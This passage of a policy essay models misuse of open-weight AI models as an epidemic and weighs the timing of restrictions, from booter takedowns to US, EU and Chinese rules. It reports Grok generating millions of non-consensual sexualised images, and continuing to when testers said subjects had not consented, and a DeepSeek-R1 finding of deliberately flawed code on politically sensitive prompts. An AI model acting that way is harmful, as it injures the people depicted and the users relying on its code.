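They then applied it to Facebook, for which searches had begun to decline in 2013. Extending the fitted curve, they forecast that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. Facebook (2018) reported 2.13 billion monthly users at the end of 2017, 14% more than a year before. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta still has widest social media reach*, gives a figure above 3 billion, although Qué!'s *La cifra de los 3.000 millones de usuarios de Facebook* (2026) notes that Meta stopped publishing a separate count for Facebook in 2023.

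Facebook's data scientists had mocked Cannarella and Spechler's forecast as soon as it appeared. They used the same methods to predict that Princeton, where the two worked, would have no students by 2021, according to The Register's *Facebook debunks Princeton's STUDY OF DOOM in epic comeback* (2014).

The forecast failed for reasons that also apply to misuse. In its equations, as long as one person has left or refuses to join, R can only grow, so every network eventually collapses. The data could not test this assumption. Cannarella and Spechler acknowledged that the searches up to 2012 also fit a curve in which Facebook stayed at a constant size forever. Their evidence for a collapse was about a year of falling searches, and people may search for a website less because they have its app on their phones. Counts of forum posts or hotline reports could mislead officials in the same way.

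Small changes to the equations can also completely change the prediction. *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks* (2016) found that reasonable extensions of this model behaved very differently in the long run. Two models may fit the rise of a form of misuse equally well but give different predictions about whether it will ever fall.

If people leave because others have left, a short restriction on newcomers achieves little early on. At the rates fitted to MySpace, three months without new members at the beginning would have reduced its users by about a quarter of one percent, because almost nobody had left yet. Once half the pool had left and the other half were still members, the same three months would have reduced the remaining users by about 17%. (Both figures are calculated from the fitted values and do not appear in the paper.)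 With dropout this slow, most of the active pool is still there when the restriction ends.

People may stop using one product but continue the same activity on another. In Japan, Facebook grew at the expense of an older network, Mixi, and researchers cited in the 2016 analysis found that a model in which users moved from one to the other fitted Facebook's rise better than SIR did. Misusers can also abandon one open-weight model for a newer one. A regulator who watched only the older model would then see misuse peak and decline, even if the total number of misusers stayed the same or grew.

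## Can a restriction work once the weights are public?

A regulator who could predict when misuse would peak would still need a restriction that works at that point, when thousands of people may already have copies of the model. The SIR timing result assumes that authorities can cut transmission in the middle of an epidemic. Whether regulators can do the same for misuse of open-weight models depends on how people get and run the models, and on what the law allows.

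### Before and after release on the epidemic timeline

A delay before release takes effect when nobody is infected. In the SIR equations, everyone is still susceptible when the delay ends (S = 1, I = 0), so the same epidemic follows later unless defenders use the time to prepare.

The choice between a lower peak and a smaller total arises only while misuse is spreading. By then any restriction will leak, because some newcomers will still get the weights from a friend, a foreign website or a file-sharing network. The next table shows how much these leaks matter in an SIR model with R0 = 2 and a restriction that lasts three times as long as the average spell of misuse. The figures come from solving the model's equations, not from misuse data.

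| Share of new uptake the restriction blocks | Highest prevalence if it starts at 17% | Total if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 80% |
| One fifth | 10.5% | 75% |
| Half | 7.7% | 67% |
| All | 8.0% | 58% |

Blocking half of new uptake lowers the peak about as much as blocking all of it. Some people still take up the misuse during a partial restriction, so fewer are left for a second wave. Lowering the total number of people who take it up requires a much tighter restriction, because everyone who gets through adds to that total.

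A leaky restriction is therefore more useful against the peak. But the table is based on a constant leak, and copies of a banned model may become easier to find as people re-upload them. The restriction also has to last until most active misusers have stopped.

### What a late restriction can still reach

Companies that host models are the easiest to restrict, because there are few of them and they have something to lose. *Kimi's Tightrope* explains why US law might treat them differently from people who download a model. A download could count as an exempt transfer of "information", but a US company that needs a contract with Moonshot AI to sell access to the Kimi K3 model is clearly doing business with a foreign firm. The US Commerce Department has a little-used power to block such transactions on national security grounds.

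Companies that build models into their products are also easy to identify. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that Cursor and Windsurf, two major AI coding platforms, have integrated models from Z.ai, which it calls by its older name, Zhipu. Removing a model from such products would affect many ordinary users at once, but not a misuser who runs the model privately.

Computing power is a barrier only for large models, not for a deepfake model that runs on a laptop. Graham Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Cloud companies could refuse to rent this hardware to suspicious customers, but American companies do not control the supply. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Alibaba's cloud unit and a Huawei-powered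 computing platform both made their systems compatible with Kimi K3.

Payment companies and search engines can make a service harder to buy or find without any control over the weights. Governments can also act against the use itself. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies whichever model produced the image, so offenders can't avoid it by switching models. But enforcement relies on someone finding the image, and the law doesn't cover images that offenders keep to themselves.

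### Files that people had already copied

In early May 2013, the American group Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. The State Department wrote to the group on 8 May, arguing that posting the files online might amount to exporting weapons without a licence. The group took the files down the next day. Forbes reported that people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, and copies were soon on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay.

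The order came about as quickly as a government can act after a release, yet it had no visible effect on either the peak or the total. It may have discouraged some people from downloading the files, or drawn others to them through publicity. Downloads are also a poor measure of misuse, since many people were probably just curious and few are likely to have printed a working gun. The Liberator was a crude single-shot weapon, and hobbyists later published far more practical designs. Most of the danger therefore came from later files, which an order against the first could not cover.

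Civitai banned models of real people much later in their spread, after millions of downloads. In July 2025, two months after the ban, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai by the end of 2024. However, the two counts used different methods, and copies may exist in places that nobody searched.

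The ban probably made it harder for newcomers to find a model of a particular person, but it cannot have affected people who already had the one they wanted. It is unknown whether the ban lowered the peak or the total, because neither count measures how many people make deepfakes or how many victims there are. To find out, researchers would need monthly figures from before and after May 2025, and a way to separate the ban's effect from that of newer image models.

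Nobody timed either measure to suit an epidemic curve. The State Department reacted to the publication itself, and Civitai to pressure from payment companies.

### Police action against sellers of attacks

The best measurements of a rebound come from denial-of-service attacks, a much older kind of misuse that doesn't depend on AI. Such an attack floods a website or game server with traffic until it stops working. Sites known as booters sell these attacks for as little as a few tens of dollars a month. Booters resemble open-weight models in that the means of attack remain available after police close a site, so somebody can open another.

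*Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police operations and other events. Closing a single booter, a site that sells denial-of-service attacks, reduced attacks only briefly, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Broader action had a longer effect. In December 2018, the FBI led an operation that combined arrests with the seizure of 15 sites, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

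A one-third reduction in attacks for ten weeks prevents about 6% of a year's total, assuming that attacks would otherwise have stayed level and that customers did not postpone theirs.

Closing a marketplace also had a long effect. In October 2016, the hacking forum HackForums shut the section where booters advertised, and attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. The drop would make sense if newcomers learned about booters from other members. But losing the advertising would have reduced sales even if no customer had ever copied another.

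From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people in Britain who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. It wanted to reach people before they became customers. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. The difference could have many other causes, but it suggests that a measure can slow new uptake without removing the tools.

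Sellers recovered quickly from a larger, later operation. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Anh Vu and colleagues, 2025) studied its two waves of seizures, which began in December 2022 and May 2023. More than half the sites seized in the first wave returned, after a median of one day. All those seized in the second wave returned, after a median of two days.

Their customers returned more slowly. Visits to the reopened sites were 80% to 90% lower than before, perhaps because customers did not know the new addresses or feared that police were running the sites. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the second had little effect, and the reduction lasted about six weeks at most. By the same arithmetic as before, the reduction amounts to 2% to 5% of a year's attacks.

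These operations reduced attacks for a few weeks and probably lowered the annual total slightly. They may also have lowered a peak, since police timed them for the run-up to Christmas, when attacks on gaming services tend to surge. Police could time a short measure well because this peak comes at the same time every year, but misuse of a new AI model follows no such yearly pattern. The data also count attacks rather than attackers, so they cannot show how many customers gave up for good. In an SIR model, those permanent exits are what would reduce the total.

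### Models that a company can switch off

A company that hosts a model can cut off current misusers as well as newcomers. In SIR terms, it can act directly on the infected, but people who lose access have not necessarily recovered and may resume misusing the model when they regain access.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a test of this. In late December 2025, large numbers of users on the social network X began asking it to undress women and girls in photographs or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's images that the chatbot produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

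The limits probably ended the surge of public images on X, but only after 3 million had been made. The average was about 270,000 a day, so imposing the limits even one day earlier could have prevented many. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement could still get sexualised images of people, even when they told it that the subjects had not consented. The effect on the total is uncertain because users could switch to Grok's separate app or other tools, and counts of public posts would miss those images.

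In this episode, a built-in feature reached a very large number of users almost at once, and the company could have disabled it on any day. Because the company could also have kept it off permanently, the SIR model gives no reason for delay.

The US government forced a much more drastic shutdown in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June. The directive required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

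No developer could shut down an open-weight model in this way. While the shutdown lasted, it stopped all misuse and all legitimate use of the two models through Anthropic's service, including use by American defenders, who needed no licence under the directive. Misuse in general may not have fallen, because misusers could have switched to other models, such as the open-weight GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the same month. The shutdown's effect on the peak and total of misuse is unknown without counts from before, during and after it.

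### What Washington could do about Kimi K3

Kimi K3 showed how little a government can do before a foreign company publishes a model's weights. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the model's launch the previous week had revived efforts within the administration to ban advanced Chinese models. Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model so far when Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July. Developers everywhere, including in the United States, could then copy, modify and redistribute it.

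In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that US companies may not supply without a licence. Axios' source said this would effectively cut off American access to the laboratories' models. Lawfare describes another proposal, which would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

Sanctions were a third possibility, but for a different offence. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who threatened sanctions and Entity List designations over "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, in this case an American model. A restriction imposed for this reason would begin when officials decided that a company had stolen intellectual property, regardless of how much misuse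 was occurring at the time.

Supporters of restrictions have several reasons besides misuse. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Code written for a small company may end up in a defence system. The article calls the status quo "untenable" but predicts that a rushed ban would fail because people have already downloaded copies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that an outright ban could be nearly impossible for the same reason.

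A ban would still affect companies that obey it. That may be enough for the harms CrowdStrike's finding suggests, since the aim is to protect those companies and their customers from flawed code. Depending on compliance is a serious weakness when the aim is to prevent misuse, because criminals are the least likely to comply. Defenders like Hugging Face, which needed GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach, would comply.

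Opponents of restriction emphasise what ordinary users would lose. Nvidia's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, also signed by Microsoft and Meta, argues that open weights lower costs and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. It also concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them after release. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that US rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in developing them.

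Some writers reject both a ban and an exemption. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every model from any country. Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but wants their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, as developers of closed models should. Testing before release would avoid the problem of existing copies. But a government would still have to get foreign developers to submit their models, and if a developer released a model untested, the government would have only the measures available after release.

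Congress has considered a milder approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill might change which model a business chooses, but it gives misusers no reason to switch. On 2 December, Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries.

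### Export controls and free speech

Export controls work by requiring permission for a transfer, so they become much less effective once a file is available to everyone. A US rule of January 2025 controlled the export of certain closed model weights but excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

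The United States could instead require licences before its own developers publish weights. Just Security objects that developers would have to verify who their users were, which would destroy open access, and that export controls would do little about misuse inside the country. Losing open access would be a real drawback of the policy. Whether it would reduce domestic misuse depends on its design, since a licence that kept the weights private altogether would also keep them from people in the United States who would misuse them.

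By October 2026, the administration had created what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. It had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models were covered. It was also unclear whether companies could still share covered models with foreign governments.

Any such system may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Ben Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that a licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way. Federal appeals courts have treated the source code of encryption programs as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Weights are harder to classify because even experts cannot simply read them.

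If weights are speech, the timing of a restriction also matters legally. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing, but a restriction on weights works best before publication. Punishing harmful use afterwards is easier to justify in court but much less effective at limiting access.

Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015 over its printed-gun files, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let it put them back online while the case continued. The majority reasoned that if the government eventually won, files posted in the meantime would remain available abroad essentially forever, whereas waiting would harm the group only temporarily. The court did not decide whether the restriction violated the First Amendment. Its reasoning supports holding back a dangerous model during a legal dispute, but gives much less support to banning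 one that is already public.

### The European power to recall a model

The EU AI Act allows for restrictions after release. If necessary, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

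The Act exempts some open-source models from part of its paperwork, but not those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Because the threshold measures training computation, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are not enough to determine whether the model exceeds it.

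A recall order could make a developer remove its official download page and close its hosted service in Europe, but it could not erase copies on private machines. The fine gives a company with European customers a strong reason to comply. It has less effect on a foreign laboratory with little business there, and none on an anonymous person who re-uploads the weights. The threat of a recall may therefore matter most before release, when it gives developers a reason to test a model and delay it if necessary.

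### China's choice

The Chinese government can stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing. In July 2026, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that the options included barring public release. Nine days after Reuters reported the talks, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but he stressed security and control in the same speech.

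Webster infers that Beijing did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable, since it could have stopped all three releases. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve many users while training new models. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could lead to a crackdown on open releases, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, because China already monitors its internet closely.

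On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. The ministry says attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure, so both measures address defensive as well as commercial concerns.

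The draft treats hosted models the opposite way from the American directive of June. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services, because the ministry does not count this as exporting the technology. Sending a restricted technology abroad for someone to run locally would count as an export. Chinese companies would therefore control the access that the rules allow, and could still cut off anyone who misused a model.

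China's proposed export controls exclude technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would therefore not cover GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, even if new versions with the same abilities needed permission. It also proposes simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it is not a general ban on open weights.

Companies had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, while public consultation on the final rules ran until 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account affiliated with state television, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Registration gives officials a chance to intervene before a model is published, but a registered model is not necessarily safe. If a published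 model later caused serious damage inside China, officials could block its successor but could not recall the model.
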